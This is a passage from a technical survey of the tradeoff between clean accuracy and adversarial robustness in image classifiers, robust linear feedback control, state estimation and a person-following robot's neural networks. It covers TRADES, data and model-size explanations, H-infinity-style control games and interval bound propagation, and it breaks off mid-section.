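The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that an allowed alteration can push across its decision boundary. In the constructed problem, the averaging classifier has a clean error of 0.13% and a boundary error of 99.74%. Using the strong feature alone gives a clean error of 5% and a boundary error of zero. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has a clean error of 12.7% and a boundary error of at least 41.5%.

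TRADES gives each kind of error its own term in the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)+\frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L\big(f_\theta(x_i),f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big].$$

The left-hand term is the ordinary loss. The right-hand term penalizes a changed output, and so pushes the decision boundary away from the data. This penalty doesn't contain the correct label $y_i$, so engineers can also compute it on unlabelled images. The penalty's weight, $1/\lambda$, is the balance parameter.

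Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of this parameter on ResNet-18, a small network, using CIFAR-10. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points, from 91.3% to 87.0%, and raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points, from 26.5% to 44.7%. Raising it further to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and added only 6.0 points of robust accuracy. On handwritten digits, raising it from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by just 0.25 points.

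The split describes the tradeoff but doesn't explain it. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the tradeoff with a line cut into stripes of width $\varepsilon$ whose labels alternate between two classes. The perfect classifier has no clean error, but an attacker can move any point into a neighbouring stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of 50% with or without the attack. In this example the attack changes the correct label, which small pixel changes to a photograph are not supposed to do.

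### Useful but fragile features

The first explanation is that real images resemble the problem constructed by Tsipras and colleagues. Ilyas and colleagues, as summarised in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, attribute the tradeoff to features that predict the label well but are sensitive to small changes. Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore these features, so it loses the information they carry.

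Tsipras and colleagues looked for this effect in linear classifiers that separate handwritten 5s from 7s. The standard classifier gave some weight even to pixels very weakly linked to the label. The adversarially trained one used only pixels whose link to the label exceeded a threshold that depended on the attack budget. On the training digits, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised accuracy under attack from 13.7% to 76.1%.

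They then applied standard training to only the pixels strongly linked to the label. This also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. The mechanism therefore operates on real images, at least for a linear classifier and a large attack budget of a fifth of the pixel range. A more flexible classifier might avoid losing accuracy by finding other features that survive the attack.

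### Distances between image classes, and flaws in training

Accuracy and robustness must conflict if an attacker can turn an image of one class into an image of another. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues checked whether this is possible in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) by measuring how far apart the classes are in four datasets. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, which is also how the attack budget is defined. The table converts their figures to the 0–255 scale. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet merges some ImageNet classes into a few broad groups.

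| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 25.5 | 188 | 207 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 54 | 56 |
| SVHN | 8 | 24 | 28 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1.3 | 46 | 57 |

These figures exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images. On CIFAR-10, the closest two images of different classes are 54 apart, and an attacker who alters each by 8 can bring them at most 16 closer together.

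Yang and colleagues proved that an accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are at least $2r$ apart and the attack budget is less than $r$. The classifier assigns each image to the class that contains the nearest possible image. An attacked image is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so the classifier's answer stays the same. The constructed problem doesn't meet this condition because its weak features come from overlapping distributions. Yang and colleagues concluded that the tradeoff in image classification comes from current training methods and is not inherent.

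The proof helps less in practice than this conclusion suggests, because its classifier needs to know every image that could belong to each class, while a real learner has only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that separation between existing images doesn't guarantee separation between all possible images. In the study by Bartoldson and colleagues, people mislabelled some attacked images, which is also evidence against a clean separation at the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

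Yang and colleagues compared accuracy on training and test images to find out why adversarial training loses accuracy in practice. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network correctly classified 99.8% of unaltered training images but only 83.5% of unaltered test images. The standard network scored 100% and 93.8%. Under attack, the adversarially trained network's accuracy was 50 percentage points lower on test images than on training images.

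Adversarially trained networks thus fit their training data but generalise poorly. Yang and colleagues tried to correct this with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of plain adversarial training from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 83.5% to 85.2% but slightly lowered robust accuracy. A standard network with dropout reached 93.9% clean accuracy on the same dataset. Better training technique can recover some of the lost clean accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 dropout recovered less than a fifth of it.

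### Too few examples

In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) also started from networks that fit their training data perfectly. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified every training image correctly even under attack, and they suspected it had too few examples to generalise well. This explanation is surprising at first, because a correctly labelled altered image is an extra example and should help the network learn.

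*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) uses a problem with three inputs to show how a correct extra example can do harm. Suppose the right answer is always $x_1 + x_3$, so the correct weights are (1, 0, 1). A learner fits a linear rule, and when several rules fit the data equally well, it picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

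Its only training example is (0, 0, 1), with the answer 1. The learner chooses the weights (0, 0, 1), which miss the effect of $x_1$ but correctly ignore $x_2$. Then it receives a second correct example, (1, 1, 0), also with the answer 1. The first two weights now have to add up to 1, and the smallest solution makes them equal, giving (0.5, 0.5, 1). This improves the weight on $x_1$ but worsens the weight on $x_2$.

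The net effect depends on how much each input varies in ordinary data. Suppose the inputs vary independently around zero, and the average of $x_1^2$ is 1 and the average of $x_2^2$ is 10. The mean squared error is 1 before the second example and 0.5² × 1 + 0.5² × 10 = 2.75 after it, so the correct example nearly triples the error. The problem disappears when there are enough examples to determine all three weights.

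The 2019 paper has a version closer to adversarial training. The correct output is a staircase function of the input, level around each whole number, and most of the data lie exactly on whole numbers. Standard training on a few points fits a straight line, which is nearly right for most inputs. Adversarial training also requires the output to stay level around each training point, which forces a more complicated curve that is inaccurate where data are missing. In simulations, adversarial training had a larger error than standard training when there were few examples, but a smaller one when there were many. The training problem is convex, so a computer can reliably find its best solution, and a poor optimisation method can't be the cause of the larger error.

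Unlabelled data can supply the missing information. Robust self-training first trains a standard network on the labelled examples and uses it to label many unlabelled ones. It then trains a second network adversarially on both sets. In the three-input problem, the unlabelled data show that $x_2$ varies much more than $x_1$, so changing the weight on $x_2$ affects the predictions more than changing the weight on $x_1$. The resulting weights are about (0.91, 0.09, 1), and the error falls to 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, for linear problems with noise-free labels, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than standard training.

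The CIFAR-10 experiments used 500,000 unlabelled images that *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) had selected from a larger collection of small photographs. The attack budget was 8.

| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | none | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Standard self-training | 500,000 | 96.4% | 0.3% |
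| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Both kinds of network received the same additional images, which narrowed the gap in clean accuracy between them from 7.9 points to 4.6. A shortage of data therefore seems to cause at least two fifths of the original loss. The rest might disappear with still more data, or it might have another cause.

Experiments with smaller training sets don't settle this. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap on CIFAR-10 shrinks with more training images, and extrapolated that it would eventually close. Tsipras and colleagues reported nearly the opposite. In their experiments, adversarial training could raise clean accuracy when examples were scarce, most clearly on handwritten digits, but lowered it on the full dataset. Raghunathan and colleagues found no such loss on the digits and attributed the difference to how each group set the network's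 starting weights.

Data requirements are clearer for robust accuracy. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes that form overlapping clouds of points in $d$ dimensions. A single example is enough to learn a classifier with at most 1% clean error. Any learning algorithm needs a number of examples that grows roughly as $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$ to do much better than guessing under attack. For nearly black-and-white data, rounding each value to one of two levels removes the extra requirement, which helps explain why robustness is much easier to achieve on handwritten digits than on photographs.

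*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports that increasing the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images from 200,000 to 500,000 raised robust accuracy by 1.83 points, but that adding more helps only as long as the images still relate to the original classes.

### Networks that are too small

A small network may be unable to fit its training data and also respond smoothly to changes in the input. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant $L$, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that causes it. For a network with $p$ adjustable weights that fits $n$ noisy examples with $d$ input values each, they proved that, leaving out constants and logarithms,

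$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}} .$$

The network has to fit the examples with an error below the noise level in their labels. About $n$ weights are enough to fit the data, but the output can then change sharply between nearby inputs. Keeping $L$ at a moderate constant takes about $n \cdot d$ weights.

The proof first bounds the probability that one fixed smooth function matches random labels of +1 and −1. In many dimensions, the values of a smooth function cluster tightly around their average, so the function rarely comes close to both +1 and −1. This property of the data is the isoperimetry in the title. The chance that the function fits all $n$ examples is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A network with $p$ weights can represent roughly $e^{p}$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which can be rearranged to give the law.

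Bubeck and Sellke roughly compared their law with experiments on handwritten digits. They replaced the 784 pixels with an effective dimension of 15 to 150, because real digits vary in far fewer ways than arbitrary images do. The law then requires one to ten million weights, and in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues good robust accuracy appeared between 0.2 and 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion weights, when the robust networks of the time had 0.1 to 1 billion. They called the comparison highly speculative. The law concerns the fit to training data and measures changes by Euclidean length, while the experiments measured test accuracy under limits on each pixel.

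Later work has weakened the case for $n \cdot d$ as a general requirement. According to *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022), about $n$ weights may be enough for data that don't have the clustering property. *Does Order Matter* (2026), by More, Das and colleagues, connected the law to robust error on new data, a link that Bubeck and Sellke had left open. The paper's lower limit on $L$ for arbitrary data grows only as $n^{1/d}$. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 images and 3,072 values per image, that factor is 1.004, so the limit hardly constrains $L$.

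The network in the study by Raghunathan and colleagues was large enough to classify every training image correctly under attack, but it still lost 7.9 points of accuracy on new images. This is also evidence against network size as the main cause of the loss on CIFAR-10. Size may still affect generalisation, since larger networks usually lose less accuracy, but Bubeck and Sellke's law doesn't predict clean accuracy on new images.

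### Theory from 2026

The newest results suggest that whether the loss is inherent depends on the size of the attack relative to the useful signal. Tsipras's and Schmidt's problems, which both use many noisy, normally distributed features, show the difference. In Schmidt's problem, the mean of a typical feature is about 1 and the budget is at most a quarter, so the signal remains after the attack and more data solve the problem. In Tsipras's, the budget is twice the mean of each weak feature, so the attack reverses the signal and no amount of data helps.

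Wang and colleagues proved in 2026 that unlabelled examples can close the gap between clean and robust error in Schmidt's problem, and that a number growing as $\sqrt{d}$ is enough. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) analyses a case in which some examples carry a signal smaller than the budget. Adding more of these hard examples to the training set raises clean accuracy on similar test examples but lowers robust accuracy. More data can therefore make the tradeoff worse if the added examples depend on fragile features.

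Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compared the ideal boundary between two classes, which has the lowest possible clean error, with the boundary that has the lowest possible robust error under a small attack budget. They allowed both boundaries to have any shape. If the ideal boundary is smooth, the two are at most a constant times $\varepsilon$ apart. If it has corners, the distance is at most a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. Near the ideal boundary both classes are almost equally likely, so a small shift causes few additional errors. A small budget should therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, which is consistent with the 0.7-point loss that Hou and Liu measured on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 1.

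The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues covers every classifier, but Morris and colleagues describe it as a result about linear classifiers and present their own theorem as a contrast to earlier results for simple classifiers. The two theorems are compatible because the constants in the Morris theorem depend on the data, and its assumptions exclude a feature that takes only the values +1 and −1.

Their guarantee for finite data also requires the number of examples to grow as $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, with $C$ between 1.5 and 3. For a CIFAR image, a budget of 8/255 and $C$ = 2, this number has more than 9,000 digits. Fewer examples may be enough in practice, but the theorem can't show that a real network has enough.

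Even unlimited data don't always remove the loss. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, for two overlapping classes, adversarial training with any budget above zero leaves some extra clean error that more data can't remove, except in one special case. The amount depends on the budget, so it may be very small. None of these theorems determines how much of the loss on photographs is inherent. The best evidence on this is still the CIFAR-10 comparison, in which extra data removed two fifths of the gap.

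### Predictions for robots

Lechner and colleagues note that robot datasets are typically several orders of magnitude smaller than ImageNet. If a shortage of data causes the loss, robots should lose more accuracy than image classifiers. Consecutive video frames make the shortage worse because they are so similar. The remedy would be fairly easy to apply, since a robot can record unlabelled video whenever it operates, but the recordings would have to cover the conditions in which the robot will work, and the standard network would have to label them reasonably well.

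Fragile features would be harder to deal with, because more video wouldn't help a robot whose task depends on details smaller than the attack budget, such as the faint outline of a distant obstacle. Engineers could only reduce the budget or choose a different perturbation set. The choice of set can matter a great deal. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%, and accuracy under the worst rotation and shift rose from 0.2% to 73.9%. Tilting or moving a robot's camera changes its images in a similar way.

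If the training methods cause the accuracy loss, techniques that improve generalisation should help robots at least as much as they help image classifiers, because robot datasets are smaller and so easier to overfit.

The prediction from network size is uncertain because it depends on how the dimension $d$ of the images is measured. The driving networks of Lechner and colleagues take images with 23,040 values, and their baseline has 440,000 weights. For an illustrative dataset of 10,000 images, $n \cdot d$ is 230 million, about 500 times the size of the baseline and 30 times the size of the largest network they tested, which has 7.7 million weights. But with an effective dimension of 40, an estimate for ImageNet that Bubeck and Sellke cite, the requirement drops to 400,000 weights, which the baseline already meets. A smaller dataset also lowers the requirement, which partly makes up for having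 a small network. If a robot does need a larger network, compressing it afterwards to fit the onboard computer won't get around the requirement, because Bubeck and Sellke proved that their limit applies almost unchanged to the compressed network.

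## A linear feedback controller: the tradeoff in closed loop

Too little data, small networks and flawed training can all lower a classifier's accuracy, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss is inherent. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) avoids these complications by applying adversarial training to a linear feedback controller. The engineer knows the machine's equations and can compute the best controller exactly, so any remaining loss comes from the problem itself. The controller also works in closed loop, which the theory of image classifiers does not cover.

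### The system and its three costs

A linear feedback controller measures the state of a machine, such as a cart's position and velocity, and responds in proportion to it. If $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, the control is $u_t = Kx_t$, where $K$ is a matrix called the gain. The next state is

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + w_t + \delta_t .$$

$A$ describes how the state changes on its own, and $B$ describes the effect of the control. The random noise $w_t$ has mean zero. An adversary chooses the disturbance $\delta_t$, knowing everything up to the current step but not the future noise.

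Each step costs $x_t^\top Qx_t + u_t^\top Ru_t$, which penalises distance from the target state (zero) and control effort. The engineer sets the weights $Q$ and $R$. The nominal cost is the long-run average with noise alone, and the controller that minimises it is the linear-quadratic regulator. The worst-case cost has the opponent but no noise, and minimising it is known as H-infinity control. The mixed cost includes both:

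$$\mathrm{AC}(K)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\,\mathbb{E}_w\Big[\max_{\sum_t\|\delta_t\|^2\le T\varepsilon}\ \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}x_t^\top Qx_t+u_t^\top Ru_t\Big].$$

Minimising this over $K$ is the counterpart of the min-max objective for classifiers. But here $\varepsilon$ limits the average squared size of the disturbance over the whole run, so the opponent can concentrate the disturbance in one large push.

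Control engineers have long combined the nominal and worst-case problems in other ways. *Policy Optimization of Mixed H2/H-infinity Control* (2026) still uses one measure for nominal performance and another for robustness.

### The game between controller and disturbance

To solve the mixed problem, Lee and colleagues first replace the opponent's budget with a penalty. The opponent may use any disturbance $\delta_t$, but $\gamma^2\|\delta_t\|^2$ is subtracted from the objective it tries to maximize. When $\gamma$ is very large, the opponent does almost nothing, and the best controller is the ordinary regulator. Lowering $\gamma$ makes the controller more cautious. Below a critical value, no controller can keep the opponent's penalized objective finite. For a given budget, a binary search finds the $\gamma$ at which the opponent uses exactly that budget.

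The solution works backwards from the last step. Let the matrix $P$ measure the future cost of being in each state. The opponent's best move is then

$$\delta_t=(\gamma^2I-P)^{-1}P\,(Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t).$$

The expression in the right-hand brackets is where the state was about to go, and the opponent pushes it further out, most strongly in the costliest directions. The controller responds by valuing future states with a larger matrix $M$ in place of $P$:

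$$M=P+P(\gamma^2I-P)^{-1}P,\qquad K=-(R+B^\top MB)^{-1}B^\top MA .$$

Over a long run, $P$ settles to a constant, which we can compute by solving a matrix equation. The worst disturbance therefore has an exact formula, unlike the worst alteration of an image.

### A one-dimensional example

The simplest case has a single number as its state, $x' = x + u + \text{noise}$, and a cost of $x^2+u^2$ per step. With gain $K$ between −1 and 0, the controller leaves a fraction $1+K$ of any deviation after one step. The noise then produces a steady spread in $x$, and the nominal cost per unit of noise variance is

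$$\frac{1+K^2}{1-(1+K)^2}.$$

The worst disturbance of a given average power is a constant push. A push of size $\delta$ holds the state at $-\delta/K$, which costs $(1+K^2)\delta^2/K^2$ per step. The worst-case amplification, meaning the cost per unit of squared disturbance, is therefore $1+1/K^2$. Solving the game gives

$$P=\tfrac12+\sqrt{\tfrac14+\tfrac{\gamma^2}{\gamma^2-1}},\qquad K=1-P .$$

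| Price $\gamma^2$ | Gain | Nominal cost | Change | Amplification | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (ordinary regulator) | −0.618 | 1.618 | | 3.618 | |
| 10 | −0.667 | 1.625 | +0.4% | 3.250 | −10% |
| 4 | −0.758 | 1.673 | +3.4% | 2.739 | −24% |
| 2.5 | −0.884 | 1.806 | +12% | 2.278 | −37% |
| 2 (limit) | −1.000 | 2.000 | +24% | 2.000 | −45% |

The first gains in robustness raise the nominal cost much less than the last ones. Lowering the price to 4 removes more than half of the amplification that any controller can remove, and raises the nominal cost by 3.4%. Removing the rest raises the nominal cost about seven times as much per unit of amplification. At the limit, the controller cancels the whole deviation at every step, however much effort that takes.

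The reason is that the ordinary regulator sits at the bottom of the nominal cost curve, where the curve is flat. For noise of variance 1, the extra cost of any other gain is

$$\frac{2.618\,(K+0.618)^2}{1-(1+K)^2},$$

so a small change in gain costs very little. The amplification curve isn't flat at that point, and the same small change reduces it noticeably.

A penalty of 4 corresponds to an opponent whose average squared push is about 0.76 when the noise variance is 1. When each controller faces its own worst disturbance within that limit, the cautious controller's cost is 6.16 per step and the ordinary regulator's is 6.49. The cautious controller's cost is therefore 0.33 lower under attack, but it is 0.055 higher in normal operation. By the break-even formula used earlier for classifiers, the cautious controller has the lower average cost if attacks fill more than about 14% of the operating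 time, assuming they come in long spells.

### How large the extra cost can be

For systems with many state variables, Lee and colleagues proved an upper and a lower limit on the extra nominal cost of the cautious gain $K_\gamma$ over the ordinary gain $K_\star$. For large $\gamma$, and leaving out factors that depend on other properties of the system, the limits are

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2\,\eta^2}{\gamma^4}\ \lesssim\ \mathrm{NC}(K_\gamma)-\mathrm{NC}(K_\star)\ \lesssim\ \frac{\sigma_w^2}{\gamma^4\,\nu}.$$

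NC is the nominal cost and $\sigma_w^2$ is the noise variance. The number $\nu$, the smallest singular value of the controllability gramian $\sum_t A^tBB^\top(A^t)^\top$, measures how strongly the control can move the state in the direction where it has least influence. The gramian adds up the effects of control inputs over several steps. The number $\eta$ measures how strongly disturbances build up in the most responsive direction under the ordinary regulator.

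The upper limit is small when the system is easy to control in every direction. The lower limit is large when disturbances easily excite some mode of motion, such as a swaying load. Both limits fall as $1/\gamma^4$, so doubling $\gamma^2$ cuts the extra cost to roughly a quarter. In the one-dimensional example, the extra cost drops from 0.43% at $\gamma^2=10$ to 0.10% at $\gamma^2=20$.

Lower controllability mainly increases the nominal cost of extreme caution. If a weaker motor moves the state only half as far per unit of control, the system is $x' = x + u/2 + \text{noise}$. A 24% cut in amplification then raises the nominal cost by 4.1%, compared with 3.4% for the stronger motor. The most cautious controller raises it by 95%, compared with 24% for the stronger motor.

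The limits are better for identifying difficult systems than for predicting a cost. At $\gamma^2=4$, the full lower limit for the original one-dimensional example is 0.018, a third of the true extra cost. The upper limit has an unspecified constant and holds only for $\gamma^2$ above about 6.2 in this example. Both limits also apply to the version that penalizes the adversary's perturbations. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which extends the work, only conjectures that a fixed budget gives similar results.

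Experiments by Lee and colleagues support the conjecture. They simulated a system with a position and a velocity. The control changes the velocity, and a parameter sets how far the velocity moves the position in one step. Lowering the parameter makes the position harder to control. At a fixed budget, lowering it raised both the nominal and the mixed costs and widened the gap between the ordinary and cautious controllers.

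They also compared four controllers on a linear model of a Boeing 747's pitching and forward motion. The ordinary regulator did best under pure noise, and the adversarially robust controller came close. The adversarially robust controller had the lowest cost when the average of the noise slowly rose and fell. It also had the lowest cost under the worst-case disturbance, as expected, because that is the cost it minimises.

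### Estimating the state from noisy measurements

A real robot rarely measures its full state. It usually estimates its state by combining noisy sensor readings with a model of its motion. The standard method for linear systems is the Kalman filter, which has the smallest mean squared error when the noise is Gaussian. In *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021) let the opponent alter the sensor readings, which resembles altering an image more than pushing the machine does.

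The tradeoff now depends on observability, which is how strongly differences in the state show up in the readings. When observability is low, the filter has to multiply small differences in the readings by large weights, which also amplify an attacker's changes. In simulations, errors rose both with and without an attack as observability fell, and the tradeoff became more severe.

The same researchers tested whether a nonlinear estimator could avoid the tradeoff. A small neural network, with two layers of ten neurons, had roughly the same tradeoff as the linear filter. The network's true errors under attack may be somewhat higher than measured, because the researchers approximated the worst attacks on it with 100 steps of projected gradient ascent instead of computing them from an exact formula.

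Robust filters can also help when there is no adversary. When the researchers added a regular oscillation to the sensor readings to imitate drift, the adversarially robust filter was substantially more accurate than the Kalman filter and slightly more accurate than a filter that minimises average error under a cap on amplification. With ordinary noise, the Kalman filter was the most accurate. The pure worst-case filter was too cautious in both tests.

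The 2023 paper by Lee and colleagues combines estimation and control. Its bounds on the extra estimation error resemble those for control, but depend on observability instead of controllability. In a one-dimensional test, the lower bound closely followed the true extra error, but the upper bound was several orders of magnitude too high. Poor observability and poor controllability also made each other's effects worse. Lee and colleagues know of no algorithm that provably finds the best controller in this combined setting, although their method works well in practice.

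### Errors in the model and in the noise estimate

Nominal cost is calculated as if the engineer's model were correct. To test a case where it isn't, Lee and colleagues simulated balancing a pole on a cart, with a camera measuring one point on the pole. They designed the controllers for a linear approximation of the system and ran them on the full nonlinear equations, with slight random noise and no opponent.

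The adversarially robust controller had a significantly lower cost than the standard one at all three heights of the measured point, and the gap widened as the point moved down the pole. It was designed for a small budget of 0.015, which also protected it against errors in the approximation. Robustness improved ordinary performance because the standard controller was optimal only for a simplified model of the machine. A conventional mixed design performed about as well as the adversarially robust one.

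The noise statistics may be wrong too. Martin and Belgioioso (2026), in *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control*, studied the case where the engineer has only a sample of past disturbances. Their controller minimises the cost under the worst noise distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the sample. They compared it with an ideal controller designed from the true distribution.

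They proved that, if $\rho$ is large enough for the set to include the true distribution, the extra cost grows at most linearly while $\rho$ is small and at most quadratically beyond that. For independent noise of variance 1 and a representative sample, the upper bound is about $2\rho(2+\rho)$, or 4% at $\rho=0.01$ and 42% at $\rho=0.1$. Guaranteeing that the set includes the true distribution would take a prohibitively large sample even in their small test problem, but the bound often held there without that guarantee.

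A little robustness lowered the true cost with only 50 or 100 samples, but only raised the cost with many more. Scarce data had nearly the opposite effect on Raghunathan and colleagues' classifiers, but Martin and Belgioioso's controller guards against errors in the estimated noise, which are largest when data are scarce.

### From known states to camera images

These percentages don't predict the loss for a neural network that steers from camera images. In the linear model, a disturbance of a given size has a known effect on the state. A change of a few pixel values passes through the network first, and it may have no effect or make the network steer right on a left bend. In the one-dimensional example, the first step toward robustness loses little performance because the cost function is smooth and the controller is exactly optimal, so the same may not be true of a trained network.

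Perception errors also differ from the noise in the model. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) points out that these errors don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so the standard controller is no longer guaranteed to be optimal. The errors also depend on where the robot is. Near a training position, the paper bounds the error by the error at that position plus a constant times the distance from it, but it gives no guarantee farther away.

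The controller therefore has to keep the robot close to places it visited in training, which it can do only if perception stays accurate. Dean and colleagues proved that the robot can stay close to those places and perception can stay accurate if perception errors change slowly enough with position. Their basic argument assumes that the robot's position determines the image, so it doesn't cover an attacker who alters the pixels.

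Weather can change a sensor's errors even without an attacker. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, proved that a linear filter can become less sensitive to changes in sensor noise only by losing accuracy under normal noise. A simulated vehicle followed its path better with a Kalman filter when the noise was close to what the designer expected, and better with a robust filter when the noise was much larger. The tradeoff also appeared in simulated driving in clear and rainy weather, where the camera errors were non-Gaussian. However, the theory measures the average effect of noisier readings, not the effect of a single worst-case image.

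The link between difficult sensing and robustness seems to extend to learned perception. In *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021) trained networks to locate the highest visible point of a balancing pole in camera images. Control theory gives a lower bound on how much any controller amplifies sensor noise in this task. For their simulated pole, the bound is a factor of about 2.1 when the lowest 90% of the pole is visible and 3.9 when only the lowest 70% is.

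When Xu and colleagues hid more of the pole, both kinds of controller they tested, one designed by H-infinity methods and one trained by trial and error, needed more data and performed worse. Noisier perception also did more harm when less of the pole was visible. They didn't train the perception networks adversarially, so their experiment doesn't measure how much such training would reduce performance.

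## A person-following robot, 2021

In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) trained a physical robot's neural networks to withstand worst-case inputs, then recorded how well the robot did its ordinary job. They also tried to prove which kinds of error such training causes. They based the conclusion in their title on seven trained networks, each tested in seven scenarios.

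### The robot and its two networks

The robot has four wheels, a camera and a lidar. A person switches it on and off with gestures. While it is on, it follows the person at a distance of about one metre and keeps facing them.

The robot's behaviour depends entirely on two neural networks. Its control program has two states, idle and active. The first network, a ResNet50 pretrained on ImageNet, classifies each camera image as an "enable" gesture, a "disable" gesture or neither, and its output can switch the robot between the two states. In the active state, the second network turns each lidar scan, a list of 541 distances, into one of seven commands: stay in place, or drive forward or backward while going straight, left or right.

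The researchers trained the gesture network on 1,825 images and the lidar network on 2,705 scans, with another 570 scans for validation. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Verifiable Representations*, which also describes the study, Lechner (2022) adds that the scans are spread evenly over the seven commands and that the lidar network has about 361,000 weights.

### Three kinds of error

Two networks with the same accuracy can make a robot behave very differently, so Lechner and colleagues classify errors by where they fall among the possible inputs. Their definitions use a threshold $\eta$ for the loss:

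- A transient error is a single input with a loss above $\eta$, while every other input within a chosen distance has a loss below $\eta$. An example is one misread frame in a long video.
- A systematic error is a loss above $\eta$ on every input, as when a network always steers a little too far to the left.
- A conditional error is a set of inputs whose average loss is above $\eta$, while the average over all other inputs is below $\eta$. A robot that fails only in hallways has an error of this kind.

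The harm from a single error depends on the machine. As Lechner explains, a car that misses another vehicle in one of 30 frames a second may be unaffected, because the neighbouring frames correct the mistake. A robot arm that wrongly detects free space below it, even once, may drop a heavy object.

Lechner and colleagues point out that the definition of a conditional error is broad enough to include transient and systematic errors as special cases. Any network whose loss varies has a conditional error for some threshold $\eta$, because one can set $\eta$ between the lowest and highest loss and collect the inputs whose loss exceeds it. Finding such an error is therefore informative only if the researcher chose the threshold and the set of inputs beforehand.

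The thesis changes some of the definitions. It measures systematic error as the average loss divided by the largest loss, a ratio close to 1 when errors are spread evenly and close to 0 when they are concentrated at one point. It states that the thresholds for the other two types are a matter of choice.

### Safety-domain training

Ordinary adversarial training protects a small neighbourhood around each training input. Lechner and colleagues wanted to enforce broader rules, such as never driving forward when an obstacle is close. Their method, safety-domain training, uses the objective

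$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L\big(y_i,f_\theta(x_i)\big)+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k\ \max_{x\in D_i}L\big(z_i,f_\theta(x)\big).$$

The left-hand term is the standard loss on the training data. In the right-hand term, each safety domain $D_i$ is a set of inputs that all require the output $z_i$, and the loss is the highest loss of any input in the set. $\lambda$ weights this term. Adversarial training is the special case in which each domain contains the allowed alterations of one training input, $z_i$ is that input's label, and the left-hand term is empty.

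One can estimate the maximum loss over the domain with a gradient attack, as in ordinary adversarial training, or use certified training, which lowers an upper bound on that loss. A low enough bound proves that the network obeys the rule everywhere in the domain.

Lechner and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method for the gesture network and certified training for the lidar network, so "adversarial training" in their title refers to two techniques that affect accuracy quite differently.

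### Interval bound propagation

The lidar network's guarantee comes from interval bound propagation, which replaces each input number with a range and calculates the resulting range at every layer. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues developed it into a practical training method in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018).

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, illustrate it with a network that has just two inputs:

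$$y = 2-\operatorname{ReLU}(x_1+x_2).$$

ReLU is a common network function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose each input can be anything from −1 to 1. The calculation then takes three steps:

1. The sum $x_1+x_2$ lies between −2 and 2.
2. After the ReLU, the value lies between 0 and 2.
3. Subtracting it from 2 gives an output between 0 and 2.

The output is therefore non-negative for all of the infinitely many input pairs. A gradient attack could have failed to find a negative output, but that would not have proved that none exists.

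For a layer that multiplies its inputs by weights $W$ and adds constants $b$, the method tracks the centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of each range:

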